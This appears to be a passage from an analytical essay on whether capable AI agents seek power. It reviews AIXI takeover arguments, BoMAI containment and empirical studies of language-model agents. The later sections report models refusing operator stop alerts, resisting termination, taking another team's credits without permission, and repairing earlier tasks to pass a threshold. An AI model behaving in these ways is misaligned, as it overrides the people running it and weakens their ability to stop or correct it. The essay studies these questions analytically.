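A more direct argument that AIXI would seek power concerns the source of its reward. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI will probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key is pressed, because this is true. They argue that if some policy would let AIXI take over the world and secure the maximum reward for the rest of its life, AIXI would find and follow it, as a straightforward consequence of maximising reward.

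The argument that AIXI would seek control over people assumes that it learns enough about the world and expects the attempt to succeed. On one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machines, AIXI might do nothing forever because it expects any other action to lead to hell. But according to the argument, an AIXI with more ordinary beliefs would have a clear motive to gain control over people.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), describes an agent without this motive, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It acts in episodes, and in each one it tries to maximise only that episode's reward.

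The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize. It might be able to persuade the operator to go out and buy a factory, but the factory could not increase that reward.

To learn without dangerous experiments, BoMAI sometimes hands over a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over tends to zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect, but do not prove, that it will do far better than any human.

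### How the agent learns that outside power is useless

The room takes away the benefit of outside power, but BoMAI also has to believe that it does. The operator's rewards are stored in computer memory, which somebody could alter later. BoMAI might suspect that its true reward is the number in memory after the operator has left the room. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would eventually change that number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory predicts everything BoMAI has seen as well as the truth does.

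Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such theories by penalising memory use. BoMAI considers programs that model the world using unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode. A program's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000 if β is 1/2, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 1/10.

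A program that models only the room during an episode doesn't have to simulate the rest of the world until the door opens. A program in which the reward depends on BoMAI's effects outside the room has to simulate the outside world too, which should take more memory. The researchers assume that every sufficiently accurate program of the second kind needs more memory than the true model. They also assume that BoMAI considers the true model and the mentor's policy among its possibilities. From this they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

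Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the memory assumption in a public leaderboard of trained agents. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network with above-median performance. Networks for larger environments tended to be wider. A swinging pendulum described by three numbers needed a layer of only 8 units, whereas a two-legged walker described by 24 numbers needed 400. But a harder course for the same walker, also described by 24 numbers, needed 1,600, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. These networks were also built to choose actions, while the assumption is about models that predict the world. The researchers present the comparison as preliminary.

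### The price of having no outside ambitions

BoMAI is no more practical than AIXI, since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The guarantee also applies only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that before that limit, and well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it should learn that opening the door ends its rewards. The mentor could teach it this during the episodes the mentor controls.

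Making β smaller strengthens the guarantee, but it can reduce the initial weight of the true model, because that model needs memory to represent the room and the operator. As that weight falls, the proven limit on how often BoMAI consults its mentor loosens, so a safer setting may need more human help.

BoMAI's answers are also only as good as the operator's judgement, because a convincing answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal, or putting two agents in the room to debate. BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it receives high rewards. The researchers think this threat would not be credible, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

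BoMAI can still seek power inside the room, because influence over the operator is useful to it until the episode ends. The proof covers only ambitions that involve the outside world.

The short horizon also lowers its universal intelligence. Suppose BoMAI plays the seed game and each episode ends before the harvest. It will eat the grain for a reward of 0.1, even if it knows that planting would bring 0.9 in later episodes. An agent with AIXI's horizon and the same knowledge would plant. BoMAI can match a human mentor at tasks that fit into an episode, but it gives up reward in every environment where success depends on building something up over more than one episode.

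## Agents that are part of the world they act in

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, but the theorems about BoMAI, like those about AIXI, treat its policy as a rule that nothing in the room can change. POWER and universal intelligence rely on the same assumption. A real policy is a program in a computer's memory, so somebody can delete it, a full disk limits what it can remember, and a slow processor may not finish calculating in time to act. If we count the computer as part of the world, the program, its memory and its computing time become parts of the state.

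An agent that leaves its own computer out of its model of the world can be wrong about how it will act. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep sending the robot back into these rooms because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so each time it would plan to behave properly.

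AIXI therefore lacks one of the usual reasons for seeking power, which is to protect the machine that runs it. It can account for death, but it can't expect to go on acting with a damaged program. A commenter on the LessWrong post *failures of an embodied aixi* argued that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with its code. It might learn to prevent such accidents if they always lowered its reward, but the commenter saw no reason they always would.

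### A program that the world computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) aim to define intelligence for an agent that is entirely inside its environment. They start by combining Υ with *bounded optimality*, Stuart Russell's idea of the best program for a given computer. The agent gets a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. Each turn, it outputs an action and the program it will use next, which may be an improved version of the current one. If the agent runs out of steps, the computer outputs a default instead.

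They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. For any agent, there is now an environment that recognises its code and always gives it 0, but always gives every other agent 1. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. Legg and Hutter's environments can't do this because they respond only to what an agent does.

In the final version, the environment also runs the program. The definition no longer needs a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. It keeps one limit, of l bits on the length of the initial program, since the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring think of l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step the program can grow. Its value is

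V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step t, and the sum runs over everything that might. The function ρ gives the probability of each possibility, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1. The optimal agent is the initial program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value. Separate actions and observations have disappeared from the formula.

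Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. If l is 100, the agent starts as a square of ten by ten cells. Suppose the utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the square, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. One initial square might dodge the gliders, and another might build a barrier outside its original cells. If both hearts last equally long, the squares get the same score. We could call the dodging intelligence and the barrier power, but the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

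The definition scores an initial program by what happens after it is placed in a particular world. Orseau and Ring point out that the only real choice belongs to whoever writes that program, and that the programmers are part of the world too. Once the program starts running, its boundary with the environment may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent.

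An agent that can rewrite itself may also have trouble reasoning about its successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that in one model based on formal logic, a naive agent can put off an important task forever, because it leaves the task to its future self, which does the same. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by calculating every program's value and picking the best, so a program that put off everything important would score badly. Their method doesn't specify how the program should reason.

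### The same software on another machine

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed. Suppose f₁ is a program, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the world in which it pursues its goals. The program's performance is f₃(f₂(f₁)). A claim about f₁ alone is subjective because it depends on an unstated f₂. Bennett calls this mistake *computational dualism*, after Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls the body. His main example comes from Leike and Hutter's work on AIXI's reference machine.

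As Bennett says, what a program does depends on the computer that runs it. A string of bits that plays chess on one processor may do nothing on another. But Legg and Hutter score policies, and a policy already specifies what the system does after every history, so it corresponds to f₂(f₁) in Bennett's notation. The reference machine determines how much each environment counts, and we could change it without changing the computer that runs the agent.

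*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, avoids the ambiguity by writing an agent's value as V(l, M, E), where program l runs on machine M in environment E. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) uses the environment that runs the agent as the reference machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of reference machine, but makes the measure of an agent's capabilities relative to that environment.

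Bennett wants an objective measure of intelligence. He describes thinking as a change in the state of the environment, and each embodiment, such as a particular computer, as a finite vocabulary of things that can be true or false. The most intelligent policy is the least specific one that still gives correct outputs, because it is the most likely to work on new tasks. This assumes all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other assumption would attribute to the environment a preference for some goals over others. But the number of tasks depends on how we divide the world into states, much as in Thorstad's Dreamland.

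Bennett expects artificial general intelligence to be safer and more limited than people have supposed, because physical hardware severely restricts what is possible. The limits seem real, but they could give a system a reason to acquire more hardware.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world. Standard AIXI considers programs that take its actions as given and produce observations and rewards, while *Joint AIXI* considers programs that produce the whole history, including the actions. Researchers have usually assumed that this approach fails because AIXI's actions are incomputable, so no program it considers can fully account for them.

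Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in a very easy environment, where the only actions are 0 and 1 and the reward always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this rule, whereas AIXI's ordinary predictions settle on it for every sequence. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 at each step makes the predictions reliable in any computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

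They are more optimistic about giving AIXI and its environments a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. An agent with this oracle can include itself among the things it models. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. Orseau and Ring's definition includes limits on computing, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

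An agent that predicts its own actions can also come to distrust itself. In an example that Wyeth credits to a user called Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. The agent will jump in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim. POWER is calculated from the best policy, which swims, so it includes the full value of reaching the island even if self-doubt keeps the agent from jumping.

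### Renting a faster computer

Suppose a robot stands in a harbour with $100. It can settle in any of nine places, five within walking distance and four across the water. A ferry ticket costs $100. The robot's goal gives each place a reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and only the reward where it settles matters. But the robot receives the goal as nine long sums, one for each place, and has to work them out to learn the rewards.

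It must leave after a minute. Its program works down the list, which begins with the places within walking distance, and chooses the best place found so far. Its slow computer can finish two sums in that time. For $100, the robot can rent a faster computer that can finish five. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives these average rewards if the robot makes no further purchases except, where useful, a ferry ticket:

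| What chooses the place | With $100 | With no money |
|---|---|---|
| The program on the slow computer | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The program on the fast computer | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The best policy for each goal | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Renting the computer raises the robot's average from 0.67 to 0.83, but standard POWER, in the last row, falls from 0.90 to 0.83. The best policy for each goal goes straight to the right place without calculating anything, so a faster computer doesn't help, and after paying the rent the robot can no longer afford the ferry. Wyeth makes a similar point about AIXI, which has no use for calculators or scratch paper because its own computing power is unlimited. A system seeks more computing power to help it think because its planning is imperfect.

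Whether the robot has become more intelligent depends on what we count as the robot. If the agent is the program and its computer, renting has replaced a slow agent with a fast one. To compare their Υ scores, we give both agents the same environments and the same starting $100. If harbour games like this one, without the rental shop, have 1% of the total weight, the fast agent gains about 0.0017 from them. But renting has left it in a worse state, because the money is gone.

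If the agent is the program alone, the computer belongs to the environment, like the robot's wheels. Renting is then an ordinary action, and Υ doesn't change. A harbour with a slow computer and a harbour with a fast one are two environments in the sum, like the poor and rich economies. What has improved is the state. If we hold the program fixed and use the variant of POWER for imperfect agents, the state's score rises from 0.67 to 0.83. (If we already know that the program will rent the computer, the score was 0.83 from the start.)

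The robot gains 0.17 either way, and the boundary determines whether we credit the agent or its state.

Legg and Hutter's remarks support the wider boundary. They call adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If a new kind of computer made machines vastly more capable, Legg and Hutter would count those machines as more intelligent. They treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate quantity, the *efficiency* of intelligence. The robot's average reward per sum falls from 0.33 to 0.17, so it has become less efficient by that standard.

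But Υ doesn't account for how long an agent takes to choose an action, because Legg and Hutter's environments stay paused until the agent acts. Without the one-minute limit, the slow computer would also finish all nine sums, and both versions of the robot would get 0.90. A faster processor therefore raises Υ only if something limits how long the agent can calculate.

The same ambiguity arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) observes that researchers often treat a preprocessing step as part of the agent in one formulation and part of the environment in another. The two formulations can have different optimal value functions, so POWER, which is an average of optimal values, can presumably change with the boundary too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly every agent, like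 the driver in Sutton and Barto's textbook, has many plausible boundaries.

### Two ways to improve the robot

The robot could also improve without spending money, by rewriting its program so that the slow computer can finish five sums in a minute. Its average would rise to 0.83, as before, but it would keep the $100.

| What we count as the agent | Renting a faster computer | Rewriting the program |
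|---|---|---|
| The program and its computer | The agent changes | The agent changes |
| The current program | The state changes | The agent changes |
| The program as first written | The state changes | The state changes |

The last row corresponds to Orseau and Ring's definition. They score only the initial program, and its score already includes any improvements it is likely to make. Under the other two boundaries, rewriting the program makes the agent more intelligent. Depending on the boundary, renting either makes the agent more intelligent or moves it to a state where that program has more power. If we switch boundaries halfway through, we may call it both and count the same gain of 0.17 twice.

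Treating an agent as part of the world it acts in weakens the claim that intelligence and power are separate, because the separation then depends on a boundary we have to choose. It also gives imperfect planners a fairly general reason to acquire computing power, since better planning helps with any goal that is hard to plan for.

It does not follow that an intelligent system must seek power. If the robot already knows that the best place is across the water, it should buy the ferry ticket. If renting also reduced its reward by 0.2 per step, that loss would outweigh the gain of 0.17 from better planning. As in the seed game, a high Υ score requires renting only if renting increases net reward in environments that have enough weight. The rewritten program also shows that a system can become more capable without acquiring anything.

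### Where the separation still works

A defender of the two measures could reply that separating the agent from its environment is a useful simplification, though false. Wyeth points out that critics of AIXI are asking for a lot, since developing a theory of agents with limited computing power would mean finding something like the best program for any given machine, which would come close to solving AI altogether. Until we have such a theory, we could pick a sensible boundary between agent and environment and keep it fixed.

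This works for the harbour robot. Both boundaries give the same total gain, and both imply that renting is worthwhile. Using an optimal policy to predict an imperfect robot's choices is a mistake, and would be one even if the robot's computer could never change.

The simplification can also handle some effects of the hardware. In Nate Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box or do a very long calculation to unlock all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI couldn't handle this because it doesn't model its own thinking as something hardware does. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations would learn which ones produce heat. We can treat starting a long calculation as an action and the heat as its result.

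The nuclear robot is harder to accommodate because radiation makes it deviate from its policy. Predicting those mistakes requires a model in which the robot's actions can differ from the ones its policy specifies.

Copies of the agent cause another problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If we treat the second program as part of a fixed environment, defecting is always better. But identical programs in identical situations make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. An agent that sees its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate. Calculating POWER involves finding the best policy while holding the dynamics fixed, so if the copy cooperates, the calculation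 treats a payoff of 5 as available to the agent. Neither copy can ever get 5, because any change to the program changes what both do.

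## Evidence from trained agents and language models

Nobody can compute universal intelligence, and computing POWER requires a complete model of the environment and the best policy for every goal. Experiments on trained agents therefore use stand-ins for both. Researchers measure capability by game points, test scores or the share of tasks an agent completes. They measure the tendency to move to powerful states by counting how often an agent gains money, access or protection from shutdown, or by asking a language model what it would prefer.

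The proxies for intelligence and power can rise together even if greater capability doesn't make an agent seek power. Suppose two AI agents maintain a website, and the stronger one gets administrator access in 90% of runs while the weaker one gets it in 30%. The job may require that access. Both agents may also try to get it every time, with only the stronger one usually succeeding. Or training may have rewarded getting access, so the agent with more training does it more often.

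### Shutdown in a new situation

Turner and colleagues left learned policies to later work. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses part of that question with a proof rather than an experiment. It considers every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assumes the agent learns one of these at random. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's training behaviour.

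The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It never visited the states ahead during training, so we can swap their rewards without changing how well a goal fits the training data. Suppose the agent's goal gives a one-time reward of 0.8 for shutting down and 0.05 per step for staying in a room. At γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth ten times the per-step reward, or 0.5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 8 and shutting down 0.05, so it carries on. Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument implies that with n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine rooms.

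The percentage depends on the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those compatible with training. When experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun away from the end of the level, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end, which suggests that training can favour one compatible goal over another. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Their agent behaves optimally throughout training, so the theorem doesn't compare more and less capable agents.

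### Points and power in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, does allow that comparison. It consists of 134 text-based games with labelled scenes. An agent's power is the total, across the scenes it passes through, of the labels for physical energy, money, influence on well-being and social influence. The experimenters set the agent's goal, which is to score points. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games.

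| Agent | Points | Power (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered away from harm | 15.6 | 96 |
| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.8 | 101 |

In the first two rows, the more capable agent gains more power. But the agent with the artificial conscience, a classifier that penalises harmful and power-seeking actions during training, kept 89% of the gain in points over random play with only 10% of the gain in power. Scoring well therefore didn't require most of the power. Steering the finished agent lowered its points by nearly half, but one agent that scores well with little gain in power is enough to show that this is possible in these games.

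The agent trained for points also harmed other characters' well-being 77% more than the random agent and committed 62% more ethical violations. This looks more like ignoring everything except points than seeking power in particular. An agent that lasts longer in a game also passes through more scenes, so its power total can grow even if it doesn't choose power more often.

### Empowerment as a measure of capability

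*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* proposes using empowerment as a measure of capability. Its program, EELMA, learns to predict an agent's later observations from its current observation, with and without knowing its latest action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more control the agent has. The paper averages this control over the states the agent visits and compares the average with the agent's discounted reward on assigned tasks.

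Researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and a Qwen model in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 in three kinds of task. Empowerment and reward showed no relationship in online shopping, perhaps because the models found reasoning about prices harder than navigating the site. With all tasks pooled, the correlation was 0.39.

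A correlation of this kind provides little evidence about drives, because this version of empowerment depends on the policy as well as the state. In a small grid puzzle, preventing the model from reasoning before it acted reduced its empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01. Since the puzzle was the same, the fall came from the model's behaviour. The most control that any policy could have in these puzzles depends only on the environment, and the agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum as the puzzles grew.

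High empowerment doesn't always indicate competence. On tasks that used a copy of Reddit, the Qwen model left the simulated site in 41% of runs, often for the real Reddit. Leaving made many futures possible but didn't help with the task. In a customer-service test where three Qwen models passed only 3–7% of tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment because their invalid requests produced a variety of error messages.

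One case study resembles the example of the two website agents. An agent had to find a username and password before it could do its tasks as a shop's administrator. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o mini failed. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

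So the stronger agent reached the more powerful state far more often. But its tasks required the login, and the standard prompt in the appendix includes the address of the page with the passwords. The researchers caution that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily seeking power.

### Preferences without an assigned goal

In all these experiments, somebody gave the agent a task. *Utility Engineering* (2025) instead describes what 23 language models preferred when they had to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving $500,000, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much it valued each outcome. They then correlated these values with how much power each outcome would give an AI. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

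Models at every level of capability moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without physical force, and this preference did not change as MMLU scores rose. Preference for power that depended on force declined with capability, with some exceptions. If capability alone produced a preference for power, at least the preference for power without force should have grown.

However, more capable models were more opposed to having their preferences reversed in the future, which fits the bias towards keeping present desires that Gallow derived for an agent with random goals. More capable models were also better at valuing a situation according to where it was likely to lead, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. So more capable models seem to be better at judging means to an end without valuing non-coercive power more highly.

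These are stated preferences about hypothetical outcomes, and a model that prefers $500,000 in a questionnaire may never try to get it. Developers may also have trained their stronger models more heavily to reject violence, which would explain the trend for coercive power even if capability itself had no effect.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a test of how language-model agents act without an assigned goal. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another in a simulated landscape, and nobody told them to survive. The researchers conclude that the agents showed survival instincts. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many games and stories where characters try to stay alive in similar worlds. The agents may have been continuing that familiar pattern, in which case their behavior wouldn't show that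 they had worked out that survival helps with most goals.

### Following one model through training

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Each scenario gives the model a goal, and a second model judges the answer.

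*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. The developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to produce answers like those raters preferred, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The stage of training is a proxy for capability here. The table gives the share of answers that the judge scored at 0.5 or more and the average score.

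| Stage | Instrumental answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 0.30 |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 0.29 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 0.22 |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and by the end the rate was less than half its level after imitation. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to maths and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Reinforcement learning may also have narrowed the range of answers the model gives.

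The average score fell by only about a quarter from the first stage to the last, so the 0.5 threshold makes the decline look steeper. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% at the peak. Answers could be no longer than 1,024 tokens (fragments of text). If later versions reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen more unfinished answers from them.

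Alparslan and colleagues also tested a larger model from the same family. Its rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training, but was higher than the smaller model's at both stages. More capable models therefore gave more instrumental answers if we measure capability by size, but fewer if we measure it by the amount of reinforcement learning.

Some of the scenarios also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to detect. In one, the model must plan a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt and include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that suggests something underhand may simply be following instructions.

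Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, showed how much a prompt's wording affects the behavior of Qwen3 models. The study gave the models the same scenarios with a short added instruction that either encouraged them to keep control of the resources they needed or told them to be transparent and accept being overridden.

| Qwen3 model | Encouraged to keep control | Told to accept being overridden |
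|---|---|---|
| 4B, follows instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 30B, follows instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 4B, reasons before answering | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, reasons before answering | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The instruction changed the rate of instrumental answers by 68 to 79 percentage points, while the small and large versions of a model never differed by more than 10. Of the two models that follow instructions, the larger one gave more instrumental answers when encouraged to and slightly fewer when told not to. A model that follows instructions better would produce both results. Hoscilowicz compared only these two conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would answer without either instruction.

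### Agents that control a computer

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models with real tools, putting them in charge of a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and assigning each one a series of maintenance tasks. An action counted as power-seeking only if the model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination more than the task required. This definition is meant to rule out the explanation that the model sought power because the task required it.

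Across 2,800 tasks, a judge model flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, but it often guessed from the list of upcoming tasks what the next one involved and started work on it. Azarm and colleagues regard much of this as hallucination, which would make it a failure of capability. The next table covers the five models for which they discuss both measures.

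| Model | Tasks completed, lowest and highest reported | Power-seeking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.3% |

The two models that completed the most tasks also have the highest rates. Ranking the models by the top of each range gives a correlation of 0.8. But each model attempted only 400 tasks, so a rate of 1.5% means about six cases and 1.0% about four. The order could change if the reviewers had judged a few cases differently.

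Persistence may also explain part of the pattern, because an agent that keeps trying completes more tasks but has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. Power-seeking occurred in 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Grok 4 Fast tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

Telling the models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 2% of tasks without the threat and 1% with it. But Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair earlier tasks, and its output openly stated that the purpose was to raise its pass rate above the 70% threshold.

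Azarm and colleagues separately recorded whether models refused to abandon their task. Partway through some runs, they sent a security alert telling the model to stop, with a code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast showed no such resistance. Counting refusals as power-seeking would therefore strengthen the link with capability. But Claude Opus 4.6 explained that an attacker might have stolen the code, and GPT-5.2 asked for proof of authority, so more capable models may just be more suspicious of unexpected messages. They were still wrong about these alerts, and whatever their reason, refusing would have made it harder for an operator to stop them.

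### When a shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to isolating why an agent takes control of something. Each of its seven tasks has an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of credit. The agent can scale the service down and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without permission. Automatic checks of the computer's state separately record whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the shortcut.

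The researchers ran ten models on eight versions of every task, three times each. They found shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. These four versions show most clearly what made a difference:

| Version | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
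| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the shortcut is useful. The models almost never took control of something when it didn't help them, even with permission. Telling them that success was critical did not change the rate. The results suggest that they took shortcuts to finish the task. In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the records confirmed, the model had tried the approved procedure first.

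Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Success rates can't explain much of this difference, because the models completed 98.9% of tasks overall when the approved procedure worked. In one run where the approved procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same problem, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

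GPT-5.5's behaviour shows that a capable model doesn't have to take a useful shortcut. But because nearly every model finished nearly every ordinary task, the completion rate can't rank the models by capability. The tasks are also short, and some shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, give an agent only a little extra control. Neither this experiment nor *SysAdmin* includes the strongest models of late 2026.

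### What a clean test would hold constant

The next table shows how far each experiment excludes the three other explanations for a link between capability and power.

| Experiment | Was the extra control unnecessary? | Were success rates similar? | What had training rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Mostly | For two of the trained agents | Game points |
| *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* | No, in the login case | No | Not controlled |
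| Alparslan and colleagues | Varied by scenario | Not measured | Correct answers, in the last stage |
| Azarm and colleagues | Yes, by definition | No | Not controlled |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Yes, unless the procedure was blocked | Yes, unless the procedure was blocked | Not controlled |

*Utility Engineering* has no row because its models had no task to complete. None of these experiments varies capability while holding everything else fixed. A test could do so by comparing versions of one model with different amounts of training on problems where extra control never helps, such as OLMo's mathematics problems. By contrast, *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes agents that train on records of their own experiments, with storage space as the selection signal. An agent with more space can keep more copies of itself, so an agent that hoards storage is doing what its training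 selected for.

Suppose every version of the model has to repair a broken link on a website. The task is easy enough for all of them and requires only an ordinary account, which each version has, but the folder they work in also contains an administrator's key. Every version starts in the same state, with the same instructions and permissions. The experimenters measure how much control the key gives by counting the systems it opens, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds ambitious. They record attempts to use the key as well as successes, since a weaker model may try just as often and fail.

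The experiment must also make the model give something up for the key. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that adding options can never lower the best result an agent can achieve, provided the goal and everything else stay the same and the old options remain available on the same terms. If the model gives up nothing for the key, taking it is therefore harmless under any goal, and an agent might do so for no particular reason. In practice, acquiring something takes time and may provoke a response. If using the key means losing some of the reward for the repair, the experimenters can increase that loss until each version of the model stops taking the key.

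Researchers would then repeat the test with many unrelated goals, because one task can't establish that a tendency is regular enough to be a drive. They would also vary whether any work remains after the repair. If the more capable versions gave up more for the key only when later work might need it, they would be planning better. If they also did so when no work remained and the key couldn't help with their goal, better planning would not explain it.
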